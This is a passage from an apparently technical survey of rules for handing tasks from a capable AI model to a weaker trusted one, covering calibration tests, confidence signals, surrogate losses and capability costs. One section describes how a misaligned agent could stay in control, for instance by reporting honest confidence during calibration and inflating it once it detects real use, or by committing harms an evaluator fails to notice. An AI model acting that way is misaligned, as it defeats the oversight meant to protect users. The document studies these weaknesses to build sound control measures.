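| 0.9 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 0.026 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 12 | 3% | 0.036 |
| 0.7 | 600 | 24 | 4% | 0.15 |

Testing several thresholds increases the risk that an unsafe one passes by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of tests. Each p-value would then have to be at most 0.033, and only the 0.9 threshold would pass, so the model would keep 20% of the cases.

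*Fixed-sequence testing* does better here. The designer orders the thresholds in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, tests each one at the full 10% and stops at the first failure. The thresholds of 0.9 and 0.8 pass and 0.7 fails, so the model can keep 40% of the cases. The method needs no correction because an unsafe threshold can pass only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its single test, and the chance of that is at most 10%. The 0.7 threshold fails even though its observed error rate is below 5%, because a count as low as 24 errors in 600 cases could easily be luck.

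*Learn then Test* works with any loss between 0 and 1, so a designer could base the loss on whichever model acts, which would count the trusted model's mistakes too. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee covers only the cases the capable model keeps. *Learn then Test* can also enforce several limits at once, such as one on failed tasks and another on harmful acts, by using the largest of the p-values at each threshold. Certifying a rate of harmful acts below 0.1% with $\delta = 10\%$ still takes about 2,300 test cases with no harmful acts.

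Both methods assume that the calibration cases and the later ones are independent draws from the same distribution. If customers start asking for different things, or the company updates the model, the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also covers only the average across all the tasks the agent keeps. An agent with a 2% error rate on those tasks could still fail at 20% of the database tasks among them, if these are only a twentieth of the total.

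### What the model says about its own confidence

These methods can make a threshold safe, but the quality of the signal determines how many cases the capable model keeps. A good signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. A signal is *calibrated* if answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, but Luo and colleagues argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for this purpose. A model that reports 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, yet no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

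The easiest signal to obtain is the confidence a model states in words. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in three ways. One version was rewarded only for correct answers, and another was also rewarded for calibration. For the third, they ranked each batch of answers by stated confidence, then gave the largest rewards to confident right answers and the largest penalties to confident wrong ones.

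To treat the three versions fairly, the comparison used questions that they all got right or all got wrong. The version trained only on correctness reported an average confidence of 1.00 when right and 0.98 when wrong. The calibrated version reported 0.45 and 0.39, and the version trained to rank its answers reported 0.89 and 0.52. When each version kept only its most confident 10% of answers, accuracy was 45.5% for the correctness-only version, 53.5% for the calibrated version and 66.0% for the ranking version.

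This is a large improvement, but it did not make the model useful for medicine. The version trained to rank its answers had to decline 97% of the medical exam questions to reach the 75% target. The model is small and dates from 2024, so the result is better evidence about training methods than about what the strongest models can do.

### Reasoning length

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they tend to write more when a question is hard. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, used the length of this reasoning to decide which questions to hand over. To hand over 10% of questions, they set the threshold at the length that 10% of responses exceed.

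Zellinger and Thomson tested three models on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Handing over 7.5% of the questions cut Qwen3 235B's error rate from about 3% to 1% on those it kept. DeepSeek R1's accuracy rose from 94% to 97% when it handed over 20%. OpenAI's o3 did not improve. They suspect that OpenAI had optimised o3's reasoning in some way that weakened the link between the length of its reasoning and the difficulty of the question.

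An error rate of 2.8% on 500 questions is only 14 mistakes, so Qwen3's improvement depends on the signal catching around ten of them. The study also assumed that the questions went to a human expert who is always right, so a handover could never produce a wrong answer. A weaker trusted model might well fail on the very questions the capable model thought about longest.

### Token probabilities, repeated sampling and disagreement

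Other signals use the model's word probabilities or its repeated answers to the same question, rather than its stated confidence or how long it thinks. *Token entropy* measures how spread out the model's probabilities are over possible next words, averaged across the answer. *Self-consistency* is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. *Semantic entropy* groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups.

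Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, compared these signals with disagreement between two models. They worked in the usual direction, with a weak model passing cases to a strong one. The benefit of passing on a case is the strong model's chance of being right minus the chance that the weak model's answer is right. Measuring either chance requires an answer key, so they let the strong model's answers stand in for the truth. The weak answer's chance of being right then becomes the chance that the strong model would give the same answer. The strong model's own chance becomes the probability that two of its answers match. The difference simplifies to a score they call *corrected disagreement*:

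$$S = P(Y_s \neq y_w) - P(Y_s \neq Y_s'),$$

where $y_w$ is the weak model's answer and $Y_s$ and $Y_s'$ are two independent answers from the strong one. The subtraction matters because a strong model that keeps contradicting itself is probably guessing too.

The table shows accuracy when the weak model draws eight answers per question, keeps one, and hands over the 20% of questions with the highest scores. The last row ranks questions by the true benefit, which nobody would know in practice.

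| Signal | Maths | Database queries | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions passed on | 46.7% | 54.4% | 44.9% |
| Token entropy | 53.2% | 59.4% | 50.7% |
| Self-consistency | 56.8% | 62.0% | 49.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 56.7% | 62.0% | 49.3% |
| Corrected disagreement | 57.5% | 64.2% | 52.0% |
| Best possible ranking | 66.2% | 74.2% | 64.8% |

Repeated sampling works nearly as well as disagreement in mathematics, where it is easy to see whether two answers match. It was slightly ahead when the weak model passed on half of the questions. In programming, where two correct programs can look completely different, repeated sampling does worse than token entropy. Every signal falls well short of the best possible ranking, and in programming even corrected disagreement captures only about a third of the available gain.

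Comparing the models can also be more useful than having the correct answers. With a single answer per maths question and 20% of questions passed on, corrected disagreement reached 51.3%. A predictor trained on correct answers to spot the weak model's mistakes reached 46.0%, because it didn't account for whether the strong model would do any better.

Noorani and colleagues also tested these signals on agents, using them to choose at each step whether the weak or the strong model should act. Disagreement beat the best of the other signals in a simulated online shop and in tasks that required calls to software tools. The correction for self-disagreement helped in the shop, where the strong model was highly capable, but made almost no difference in the tool tasks, where the strong model struggled. The correction may therefore help little when the strong model hands over to the weak one, since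 the model receiving the cases would be less capable.

### A confident model can have the wrong goal

None of these signals measures whether the model is trying to do what its users want. An agent that intends to copy customer records to an outside server may know exactly which command to use, so its token entropy would be low, its repeated answers would agree and its reasoning might be short. A rule based on confidence would leave the agent in control.

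Better labels alone don't solve this problem. A designer could mark each calibration case as harmful or harmless and use *Learn then Test* to enforce a limit on harm. The guarantee would be valid, but if the agent is as confident about harmful actions as about harmless ones, raising the threshold removes both at the same rate, so it can't make an unsafe agent safe enough.

Another weakness of stated confidence is that the model itself supplies the score used to decide whether it stays in control. Constant exaggeration would do little damage, because errors in the calibration data would reveal it and raise the threshold. The danger is greater if the model reports honestly during calibration and exaggerates later, when a high score would serve its own goal. It could do this only if it could tell calibration from later use, for instance by noticing signs of a test. The guarantee would then fail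 even if users' requests had not changed.

Luo and colleagues' results show that training can easily alter stated confidence. In the same model, the gap in stated confidence between right and wrong answers was 0.02 or 0.37, depending on what training rewarded. They used this to make the model more useful, but warn that someone could replace error with a measure of misuse and train a model to select harmful information.

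### Signals from outside the model

One reply is to use signals that the capable model doesn't report. This helps, but some of these signals are less independent of the model than they look. Token probabilities come from the same computation as the answer. Repeated samples come from the same model, so if it consistently pursues the wrong goal, the samples will agree with each other. Reasoning length is also part of the model's behaviour, and if Zellinger and Thomson are right about o3, training can unintentionally make that signal unreliable.

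Disagreement with the trusted model is harder to manipulate. In the tool tasks, Noorani and colleagues counted two actions as the same only if they called the same function with the same arguments. Under this test, the capable model can avoid a flag only by taking the action the trusted model would have taken.

A rule that hands over at every disagreement gives up all the benefit of the capable model, because the final answer is always the trusted model's. Running the trusted model alone would give the same answers with less computation. Suppose the capable model is right 95% of the time and the trusted model 70%, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They would disagree on 335 of every 1,000 cases. Handing all of those over would correct 35 mistakes and introduce 285, which lowers accuracy from 95% to the trusted model's 70%.

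Corrected disagreement doesn't remove this difficulty, because it uses the trusted model's answers as a substitute for the truth. If the trusted model gives the same wrong answer every time, its self-disagreement is zero and the score favors a handover as strongly as possible. Agreement between the models is also less reassuring than in El-Yaniv and Wiener's setting, where one of the voters was always right, because two language models can make the same mistake.

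Saving computation can also make the handover decision depend on the capable model again. Noorani and colleagues avoid running the receiver before each decision by training small predictors on the sender's internal representations. Here the sender is the capable model, so the predictors would read the internal states of the model whose behaviour is in doubt, though those states are probably harder to manipulate than a number the model writes down.

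A rule based on disagreement between the two models has to ignore most of it to be useful. The models may word a report or name a variable differently without any risk to the user. Counting disagreements doesn't distinguish these differences from risky ones, such as a command to delete a database that only the capable model would run.

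## Learning the rule from data, and what consistency guarantees

A designer who has records of how both models did on past cases can train a rule to decide when to hand over control, for example before deleting a database but not before renaming a variable. Training requires a loss, a number that measures how badly the rule did on each case. Much of the theory of learning to defer concerns which loss to use.

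### The deferral loss

Let $c_{\text{capable}}(x,y)$ be the cost of letting the capable model act on case $x$ when the correct outcome is $y$, and $c_{\text{trusted}}(x,y)$ the cost of letting the trusted model act. The *deferral loss* charges the rule for whichever model it chose:

$$L_{\text{def}}(r;x,y) = c_{\text{capable}}(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=0\} + c_{\text{trusted}}(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=1\}.$$

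If only mistakes matter, each cost is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The rule with the lowest average deferral loss compares the two models' expected costs case by case.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes small adjustments in whatever direction reduces the loss. The deferral loss gives no such direction. Suppose the rule scores each case and hands over control when the score is positive. Moving a score from −0.3 to −0.2 changes no decision, so the loss stays the same. The loss changes only in jumps, when a score crosses zero.

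Searching for the best rule directly can also be extremely slow. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied systems that learn a classifier and a deferral rule together, where both are linear, meaning that each divides the cases with a flat boundary. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with an error rate noticeably below 50%, even when some linear pair makes no errors. The proof assumes that two classes of problem, NP and RP, are different, as most computer scientists believe.

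In the proof, the receiver always answers "no", so the system answers "yes" only where the classifier answers "yes" and the rule doesn't hand the case to the receiver. That region is the overlap of two areas with flat boundaries, and earlier work had shown that such overlaps are hard to learn from examples. A single linear classifier is comparatively easy to find if a perfect one exists.

This hardness result does not apply directly when both models already exist, because only the rule is left to learn. But a perfect rule rarely exists, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) note that minimising the deferral loss is still intractable for most families of rules.

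Exact search is possible on small problems. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the linear problem as a mixed-integer program with two yes-or-no variables for each training case. On 1,000 noisy synthetic cases, where the best achievable error rate was 7.5%, exact search reached 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method. For larger problems, designers minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth substitute for the true loss.

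### Adding "defer" to the list of answers

Mozannar and Sontag built a surrogate for a classifier that chooses among $K$ labels and learns alongside its deferral rule. It works as follows:

1. The network gives each of the $K$ labels a score, as an ordinary classifier does.
2. It gives one more score to an extra class, "defer".
3. A softmax function turns all the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Let $p_y$ be the share of the correct label and $p_{\text{defer}}$ the share of the extra class.
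4. Training rewards a large share for the correct label. If the receiving model gets the case right, training also rewards a large share for "defer".
5. In use, the system hands over if "defer" has the highest score. Otherwise it gives the label with the highest score.

The loss on one case is

$$-\log p_y - \mathbf{1}\{\text{receiver right}\}\,\log p_{\text{defer}}.$$

Suppose the most likely label has a 60% chance of being correct and the receiver has a 75% chance of being right. The average loss is lowest when each label's share is proportional to its chance of being correct and the share for "defer" is proportional to the receiver's chance. The chances of all the labels add up to 1, so the total including the receiver's is 1.75. The most likely label gets 0.60/1.75, or 34%, and "defer" gets 0.75/1.75, or 43%, so the system hands over the case. If the receiver's chance is only 40%, the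 shares are 43% and 29%, and the system keeps the case. Dividing by the total doesn't change which option ranks higher.

If the classifier and the deferral rule are learned together, a small classifier can be trained to focus its limited capacity on the cases that the receiver doesn't already handle perfectly. This is less useful when the capable model is a frontier language model, because its developer is unlikely to retrain it just for a deferral rule, and a coding agent does not choose from a fixed list of labels.

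### Calibration and underfitting

The shared softmax makes it hard to recover the receiver's chance of being right. If that chance is $a$, the ideal share for "defer" is $a/(1+a)$, so the estimate of $a$ is $p_{\text{defer}}/(1-p_{\text{defer}})$. This estimate can exceed 100% because nothing in training keeps the share below one half. For example, a share of 60% gives an estimate of 150%.

In 2022 Verma and Nalisnick proposed a *one-versus-all* loss to fix this. It replaces the shared softmax with a separate yes-or-no question for each label and one more about the receiver. With $g$ for the scores and $\varphi(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, the loss is

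$$\varphi(g_y) + \sum_{y'\neq y}\varphi(-g_{y'}) + \mathbf{1}\{\text{receiver right}\}\,\varphi(g_{\text{defer}}) + \mathbf{1}\{\text{receiver wrong}\}\,\varphi(-g_{\text{defer}}).$$

Training raises the score of the correct label and lowers those of the other labels. It raises the "defer" score when the receiver is right and lowers it when the receiver is wrong. A logistic function then turns the "defer" score into an estimated probability that the receiver is right, which always lies between 0 and 1.

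Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues showed in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2022) that both losses work poorly when each handover carries a fixed cost $c$. In the softmax version, the fixed cost adds a term that rewards every label, right or wrong. Suppose there are 100 possible labels, the correct one is certain, and the receiver is wrong. The ideal share for the correct label is 100% when $c=0$, but falls to 10% when $c=0.1$, with each wrong label getting 0.9%.

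The correct label still comes first, but a network trained on limited data can easily mix up shares this close together. On CIFAR-100, a small network's accuracy fell as $c$ increased, even on its training images. Mozannar and Sontag's original formula differs slightly and has this problem only on cases the receiver gets wrong. Narasimhan and colleagues found similar underfitting when they extended the one-versus-all loss to fixed costs.

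### Three kinds of consistency

Both losses are nevertheless consistent in the usual sense, *Bayes consistency*. Write $R_L(h)$ for the average surrogate loss of a function $h$, $R_{\text{def}}(h)$ for its average deferral loss, and a star for the lowest value that any function could reach. A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if, for any sequence of functions $h_1, h_2, \ldots$,

$$R_L(h_n) - R_L^* \to 0 \quad\text{implies}\quad R_{\text{def}}(h_n) - R_{\text{def}}^* \to 0.$$

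In other words, perfect training on the surrogate leads to the best possible deferral decisions. The definition assumes that training can produce any function, but real training is limited to a family of functions, such as linear rules or networks of a certain size. Researchers call this family $\mathcal{H}$, which is unrelated to the harm weight $H$.

*Realizable $\mathcal{H}$-consistency* takes the family into account. It guarantees that if some member of $\mathcal{H}$ has zero deferral loss, minimising the surrogate within $\mathcal{H}$ will find a member with zero loss. The guarantee does not apply when every member makes some mistakes.

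An *$\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound* applies to every member of the family and every distribution of cases, including when training is imperfect:

$$R_{\text{def}}(h) - R_{\text{def}}^*(\mathcal{H}) + M_{\text{def}} \;\leq\; \Gamma\big(R_L(h) - R_L^*(\mathcal{H}) + M_L\big).$$

Here $R^*(\mathcal{H})$ is the best average loss within the family, and $\Gamma$ is an increasing function with $\Gamma(0)=0$. Each $M$ term is a *minimizability gap*, which measures how much lower the average loss would be if the designer could pick a different member of $\mathcal{H}$ for every case. The gaps are zero when $\mathcal{H}$ contains every function, so such a bound implies Bayes consistency.

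For several common losses, $\Gamma(t)$ is $\sqrt{2t}$, which makes the guarantee demanding. If we ignore the gaps, training would have to bring the surrogate loss within 0.00005 of its minimum to guarantee a deferral loss within 0.01 of the best.

### A surrogate with one property and not the other

Mozannar and colleagues showed that neither the softmax loss nor the one-versus-all loss is realizable $\mathcal{H}$-consistent. An invented example shows how the softmax loss can go wrong. Suppose there are two labels, and the receiver is right on type A cases (90% of the total) and wrong on type B cases. Training can choose either of the rules below and multiply all of that rule's scores by any number.

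| Rule | Type A scores: correct label, wrong label, "defer" | Type B scores: correct label, wrong label, "defer" | Error rate | Lowest softmax loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0% | 1.94 |
| Second | 1, 0, 1.1 | 1, 0, 1.1 | 10% | 1.39 |

The first rule hands over type A, answers type B correctly and never makes a mistake. The second hands over everything, so it fails on all of type B. Training produces the second rule because its surrogate loss is lower. The softmax loss penalises the first rule for giving the correct label a low score on type A, even though the system hands those cases over and never uses the label.

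If training could choose any function, it would avoid this mistake. On type A, where either choice is right, the function could give equal shares to the correct label and "defer", and it could answer type B itself.

Mozannar and colleagues proposed a surrogate that doesn't penalise unused labels:

$$-2\log\big(p_y + \mathbf{1}\{\text{receiver right}\}\,p_{\text{defer}}\big).$$

When the receiver is right, the loss adds the two shares together, so the network can put everything on "defer" without increasing the loss. Multiplying the first rule's scores by a large number now brings its loss close to zero. The second rule's loss can't fall below about 0.14, because the correct label never gets more than half of the share on type B. On synthetic data where a perfect linear pair existed, this surrogate and exact search came close to zero error, and none of the earlier methods did.

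Madras and colleagues proposed a surrogate in 2018 that is realizable $\mathcal{H}$-consistent but not Bayes-consistent. Mozannar and Sontag found that it did worse than simple baselines.

### Losses with all three guarantees

*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) generalised the softmax loss to several receivers and to any cost $c$ between 0 and 1. Deferring to a receiver now earns a reward of $1-c$, instead of earning a reward only when the receiver is right. The paper proved $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bounds for the resulting losses, but they are still not realizable $\mathcal{H}$-consistent.

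The next step was to rewrite the deferral loss before smoothing it. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, started from the identity

$$L_{\text{def}} = c\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{output is not } y\} + (1-c)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{output is neither } y \text{ nor "defer"}\}.$$

If deferring is free, only the second term remains, and the system can avoid a loss by either giving the correct label or deferring. If deferring costs as much as a mistake, only the first term remains and deferring doesn't help. Replacing each term with a smooth function produces a family of surrogates, some of which have all three guarantees. One member is the 2023 surrogate of Mozannar and colleagues, who could not determine whether it was Bayes-consistent. The new proof shows that it is if the cost of deferring is just the receiver's error.

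These guarantees made little difference to accuracy in the accompanying tests. On three real datasets, the best surrogate with all three guarantees beat the best one without them by 0.02, 0.16 and 0.05 percentage points, which is less than the variation between runs.

For general costs, the proof covers only a version based on *mean absolute error*, which penalises each share linearly, without a logarithm. This version has the simplest guarantee, but it can make the network hard to train. In 2025 Mao and colleagues extended it to several receivers and found that, with two receivers, it matched or slightly beat earlier losses. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) tested it with 8 to 32 synthetic receivers on CIFAR-10 in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*. The classifier's own accuracy was about 11%, close to random guessing among ten classes. They attribute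 this to a training signal that weakens when the network gives every acceptable choice only a small share.

### When both models already exist

In the *two-stage* setting, the models come first and training fits only the rule. This matches the case of a finished capable model and a finished trusted one. The rule then needs a single score $s(x)$, and it hands over when the score is positive. For two models, Mao and colleagues analyse a cost-weighted logistic loss:

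$$L(s;x,y) = c_{\text{capable}}(x,y)\log\big(1+e^{-s(x)}\big) + c_{\text{trusted}}(x,y)\log\big(1+e^{s(x)}\big).$$

A costly action by the capable model pushes the score up, and a costly action by the trusted model pushes it down. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives the ideal score:

$$s^*(x) = \log\frac{E[c_{\text{capable}}\mid x]}{E[c_{\text{trusted}}\mid x]}.$$

This score is positive exactly when the capable model has the higher expected cost. In the earlier worked example, the expected costs on sensitive tasks were 0.60 for the capable model and 0.35 for the trusted one, which gives a score of 0.54. Routine tasks score −0.71, so the rule correctly hands over only the sensitive tasks.

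The loss has all three guarantees for linear rules and common kinds of neural network. Earlier two-stage losses, including those in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, were realizable $\mathcal{H}$-consistent only when the costs were constant, but a deferral rule needs costs that depend on what each model does. In tests with three receivers on four image datasets, the new loss improved accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points over an earlier one.

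Narasimhan and colleagues had already proposed a loss of the same form in 2022, as a remedy for underfitting. Their method first trains a classifier with no fixed cost for handing over, then freezes it and trains only the rule. The fixed cost affects only the second step, so it can no longer damage the classifier. They also proved that any weakness in the frozen classifier adds directly to the final system's excess loss. Training a deferral rule therefore can't improve either model, only the choice between them.

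Their other method skips the second round of training. It estimates the classifier's and the receiver's chances of error, then hands over when the first is at least the second plus $c$. A designer can therefore change $c$ without retraining.

They tested both methods with receivers trained on only some of the categories, including a dog specialist on ImageNet. Both beat the older softmax and one-versus-all losses at most deferral rates, particularly low ones. When $c$ was large, those losses produced systems that did worse than the small classifier alone. The method without extra training did slightly better than the other on real images but worse on synthetic data, because a linear model could not estimate the probabilities well there.

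### How harm enters the costs

To include harm, a designer can run both models on the same tasks in a sandbox and have an evaluator label each run for failure and harm. With the earlier weights, the penalty is 1 for a failure and $H=50$ for a harmful act. If switching has no penalty, typical pairs of runs affect training as follows.

| Capable model | Trusted model | Costs | Effect on the score |
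|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds safely | Succeeds safely | 0 and 0 | None |
| Succeeds safely | Fails safely | 0 and 1 | Down, weight 1 |
| Fails safely | Succeeds safely | 1 and 0 | Up, weight 1 |
| Succeeds but does harm | Succeeds safely | 50 and 0 | Up, weight 50 |
| Succeeds but does harm | Fails safely | 50 and 1 | Up with weight 50, down with weight 1 |

The choice of surrogate matters more when some costs are this large. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard softmax loss that weights each model by $C-c$, where $c$ is the model's cost and $C$ is the highest possible cost. A run that fails and does harm costs 51, so $C=51$. On sensitive tasks, the average weights are then 50.40 for the capable model and 50.65 for the trusted one, and the ideal scores differ by only 0.005. The cost-weighted logistic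 loss leads to the same decision with a score of 0.54. Both losses are consistent, but a small error in fitting the scores would reverse the decision under the softmax loss.

Large costs also weaken the guarantee. For the softmax loss, the excess cost of the decisions is at most $2\sqrt{Cu}$, where $u$ is how far the surrogate is from its minimum. In the worked example, the best rule saves 0.025 per task compared with always using the capable model. To guarantee that the learned rule does no worse than always using the capable model, training would have to bring the surrogate within about three millionths of its minimum. This is a worst-case figure, and a real rule could do much better. The bound for the cost-weighted loss also loosens as the largest costs grow.

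Training on combined costs fixes the value of $H$ in advance. A designer who expects $H$ to change could instead adapt the method that needs no second round of training, by estimating each model's failure rate and harm rate separately and combining them with $H$ when the rule makes its decision. A hospital and a game studio could then use the same estimates with different values of $H$.

### Several trusted models

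A designer may have several models that could take over, such as a few older general-purpose ones and one tuned for database work. The obvious extension, giving each model its own "defer" class, can fail even when the loss is consistent, as Montreuil and colleagues show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates*.

The softmax loss adds a term for every receiver that gets a case right, so a case that seven receivers get right counts eight times as much in training as one that none of them gets right. On CIFAR-10 with largely redundant synthetic receivers, the system's accuracy fell from 81.5% with 8 receivers to 71.2% with 32. The classifier trained on its own scored about 91%.

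Training can instead reward only the correct receiver that already has the highest score in each case. This stops the extra weight from building up, but it also lowers the scores of the other correct receivers. In a synthetic test, a system trained this way never chose a rare specialist on cases that both the specialist and other receivers got right.

Montreuil and colleagues instead give each receiver its own yes-or-no predictor and leave the classifier with an ordinary softmax. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed near 92% with 8, 16 or 32 receivers, and in the synthetic test the system chose the specialist 99.4% of the time. When the classifier and the predictors used separate networks, training them together rather than in two stages made a difference of less than 0.1 percentage points.

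Both problems could easily arise with trusted models. A company's older models are likely to be largely redundant, and a model tuned for safe database work would be a rare specialist.

### Choosing a model and its information together

A weaker trusted model might do better with extra information, such as documentation for the system it is about to change. In their paper on expert-conditional advice, Montreuil and colleagues study rules that choose a model and a source of information together, before seeing what the source contains. Each source has a fee.

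One natural surrogate, which multiplies a loss for choosing the model by a loss for choosing the advice source, is inconsistent. Suppose the first model has an expected loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second has an expected loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first model without advice. With exponential losses, the surrogate's value is $2\sqrt{0.10\times 0.90}=0.60$ for the first model and $2\sqrt{0.20\times 0.20}=0.40$ for the second, so minimizing it selects the second. The first model's high loss with advice changes the decision even though the best choice doesn't use advice, and more data would not correct this.

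Their replacement is Bayes-consistent and also handles missing results. It uses as a reference one model whose result without advice is available for every record, then estimates how often each other option fails when the reference is right and when the reference is wrong. Suppose an option fails 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% of the time when the reference is wrong. If the reference is wrong on 20% of cases, the option's overall error rate is $0.8\times 0.1 + 0.2\times 0.6$, or 20%.

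In a simulation where only a quarter of the records included the advice, this reduced the variance of the estimates by 47.5% compared with averaging over those records alone. The gain on real tasks was smaller. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, the average cost at one fee level was 0.576 with the new method and 0.584 with a standard one.

The same idea could reduce the work of training a deferral rule. A company's logs already contain the capable model's result on every task, so that model could be the reference. The company would then need to rerun only a random sample of tasks with the trusted model.

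### A consistent rule can learn the wrong labels

Every form of consistency takes the labels as given. This is a minor assumption when labelling an image of a dog, but a harm label is an evaluator's judgement of a long series of commands, and the evaluator may miss something.

Suppose the evaluator in the worked example notices only 40% of harmful acts, whichever model commits them. On sensitive tasks, the capable model's apparent cost falls from 0.60 to $0.10 + 50\times 0.004 = 0.30$, and the trusted model's falls from 0.35 to $0.30 + 50\times 0.0004 = 0.32$. The capable model looks slightly better, so a perfectly trained rule never hands a sensitive task to the trusted model. More data from the same evaluator would make this outcome more certain.

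If the evaluator misses harmful acts at random and the designer knows the rate, dividing each harm label by the detection rate, here 0.4, restores the right averages. But misses are often systematic. An evaluator might catch every deleted database but never notice changes to who can read one. Those changes would all have harm labels of zero, which division leaves at zero, so the rule would treat them as safe. The rule would also be biased toward a model whose harmful acts were harder to notice than the other's. That seems more likely to be the more capable model, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

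Rare harms make the rule hard to learn even if the evaluator is perfect. In a training set of 1,000 tasks, about 100 would be sensitive, and the capable model would commit one harmful act on them on average. A rule that compared the two models' average losses on those tasks would choose the wrong model about 40% of the time, usually because the data contained no harmful acts. With 10,000 tasks, the error rate falls to about 6%. Both figures assume a single decision for all sensitive tasks. A rule that distinguished between ten kinds of sensitive task would have about a tenth as many examples of each.

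Mozannar and colleagues prove a guarantee for exact search that has a similar weakness. Its margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of mistakes the receiver makes in the data, so if mistakes are rare, adding data narrows it only slowly.

Designers can include extra dangerous tasks in the training set. If they sample these from real requests with known probabilities, they can keep the averages correct by giving each one a smaller weight. If they have to invent the tasks, reweighting can adjust how much those tasks count, but it can't make the models behave as they would on real ones.

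## What handing over costs in capability

Any deferral rule hands over some tasks that the capable model would have finished but the trusted model doesn't. The amount of work lost depends on the share of cases the rule hands over and how much worse the trusted model does on them.

### The deferral rate times the gap

Let $s_{\text{capable}}(x)$ be the chance that the capable model succeeds at case $x$, and $s_{\text{trusted}}(x)$ the same chance for the trusted model. The gap between them is $g(x) = s_{\text{capable}}(x) - s_{\text{trusted}}(x)$. Working alone, the capable model succeeds at a rate of $E[s_{\text{capable}}(X)]$. Each case that the rule hands over lowers the expected number of successes by $g(x)$, and the other cases stay the same. Averaging over all cases gives

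$$\text{lost performance} = E[r(X)\,g(X)] = P(r(X)=1)\times E[g(X)\mid r(X)=1].$$

The loss is the deferral rate times the capable model's average lead over the trusted model on the cases handed over. If a rule hands over 10% of cases and the average lead on them is 20 percentage points, the success rate falls by 2 points. This holds for every rule and for any score that averages over cases. If the trusted model is better on average on the cases it receives, the lead is negative and the system's score rises.

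The loss depends on which cases are handed over, so the average gap over all cases, which is what a benchmark measures, can mislead. Take the earlier example in which the capable model is right on 99% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, and the trusted model on 97% and 20%. If 80% of cases are easy, the average gap is 11.6 percentage points. Handing over 10% of cases loses 5 points if they are all hard and 0.2 points if they are all easy, whereas a designer using the average gap would expect to lose about 1.2.

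The error in the designer's estimate is a covariance:

$$E[r(X)\,g(X)] = P(r(X)=1)\times E[g(X)] + \operatorname{Cov}(r(X), g(X)).$$

The last term is zero if the rule picks cases at random and positive if it tends to pick cases where the capable model has a larger advantage. The latter is likely in practice. A rule based on confidence selects hard cases by design, and a monitor for dangerous requests selects cases in fields such as hacking, where new models may have improved the most.

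OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) shows how much the capability gap between the two models can vary. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent, in February 2026 and sent some suspicious requests to the older GPT-5.2 instead.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 56.8% | 55.6% | 1.2 points |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance coding) | 81.4% | 74.6% | 6.8 points |
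| Capture the flag (hacking challenges) | 77.6% | 67.7% | 9.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 77.3% | 62.2% | 15.1 points |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer) | 64.7% | 37.9% | 26.8 points |

OpenAI was looking for cybersecurity requests, so the hacking challenges are probably the best guide to how much capability is lost in a handover. The loss estimated from SWE-Bench Pro would be about an eighth as large.

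### A detector that makes mistakes

The worked example assumed that the rule could always distinguish routine tasks from sensitive ones. Suppose instead that a detector flags 80% of sensitive tasks and 5% of routine ones, and the capable model hands over every flagged task. Sensitive tasks still make up 10% of the total, and a harmful act is still as bad as 50 failures.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Number | Handed over | Change in total cost |
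|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 100 | 80 | 80 × −0.25 = −20 |
| Routine | 900 | 45 | 45 × 0.155 = +7 |
| All | 1,000 | 125 | −13 |

The capable model defers on 12.5% of tasks. The trusted model's failure rate is 20 percentage points higher on both types of task, so deferring lowers the success rate by 0.125 × 20, or 2.5 points, from 90% to 87.5%. The average cost per task falls from 0.195 for the capable model alone to 0.182. With a perfect detector it would fall to 0.170, so the detector's mistakes prevent about half of the possible reduction.

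The rule prevents about 0.76 harmful acts per 1,000 tasks, but causes 25 more tasks to fail. That is 33 failures for each harmful act prevented, so the rule is worthwhile only to someone who considers a harmful act worse than 33 failures. With perfect detection, there were 22 failures for each harmful act prevented.

On average, the capable model would have done harm on fewer than one of the 125 tasks this rule hands over, so more than 99% of the handovers are unnecessary. The rule still reduces the average loss, so a high share of unnecessary handovers isn't enough to decide whether a rule is worth having.

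The rate at which the detector flags routine tasks matters more. Per 1,000 tasks, handing over the sensitive ones saves 20, while flagging a share $f$ of the routine ones loses $900 \times 0.155 \times f$. The two are equal when $f$ is about 14%. Above that, it is better to leave every task with the capable model. At 14%, the detector's *precision* (the share of flagged tasks that are sensitive) is 38%, the lowest at which the rule is still worth using.

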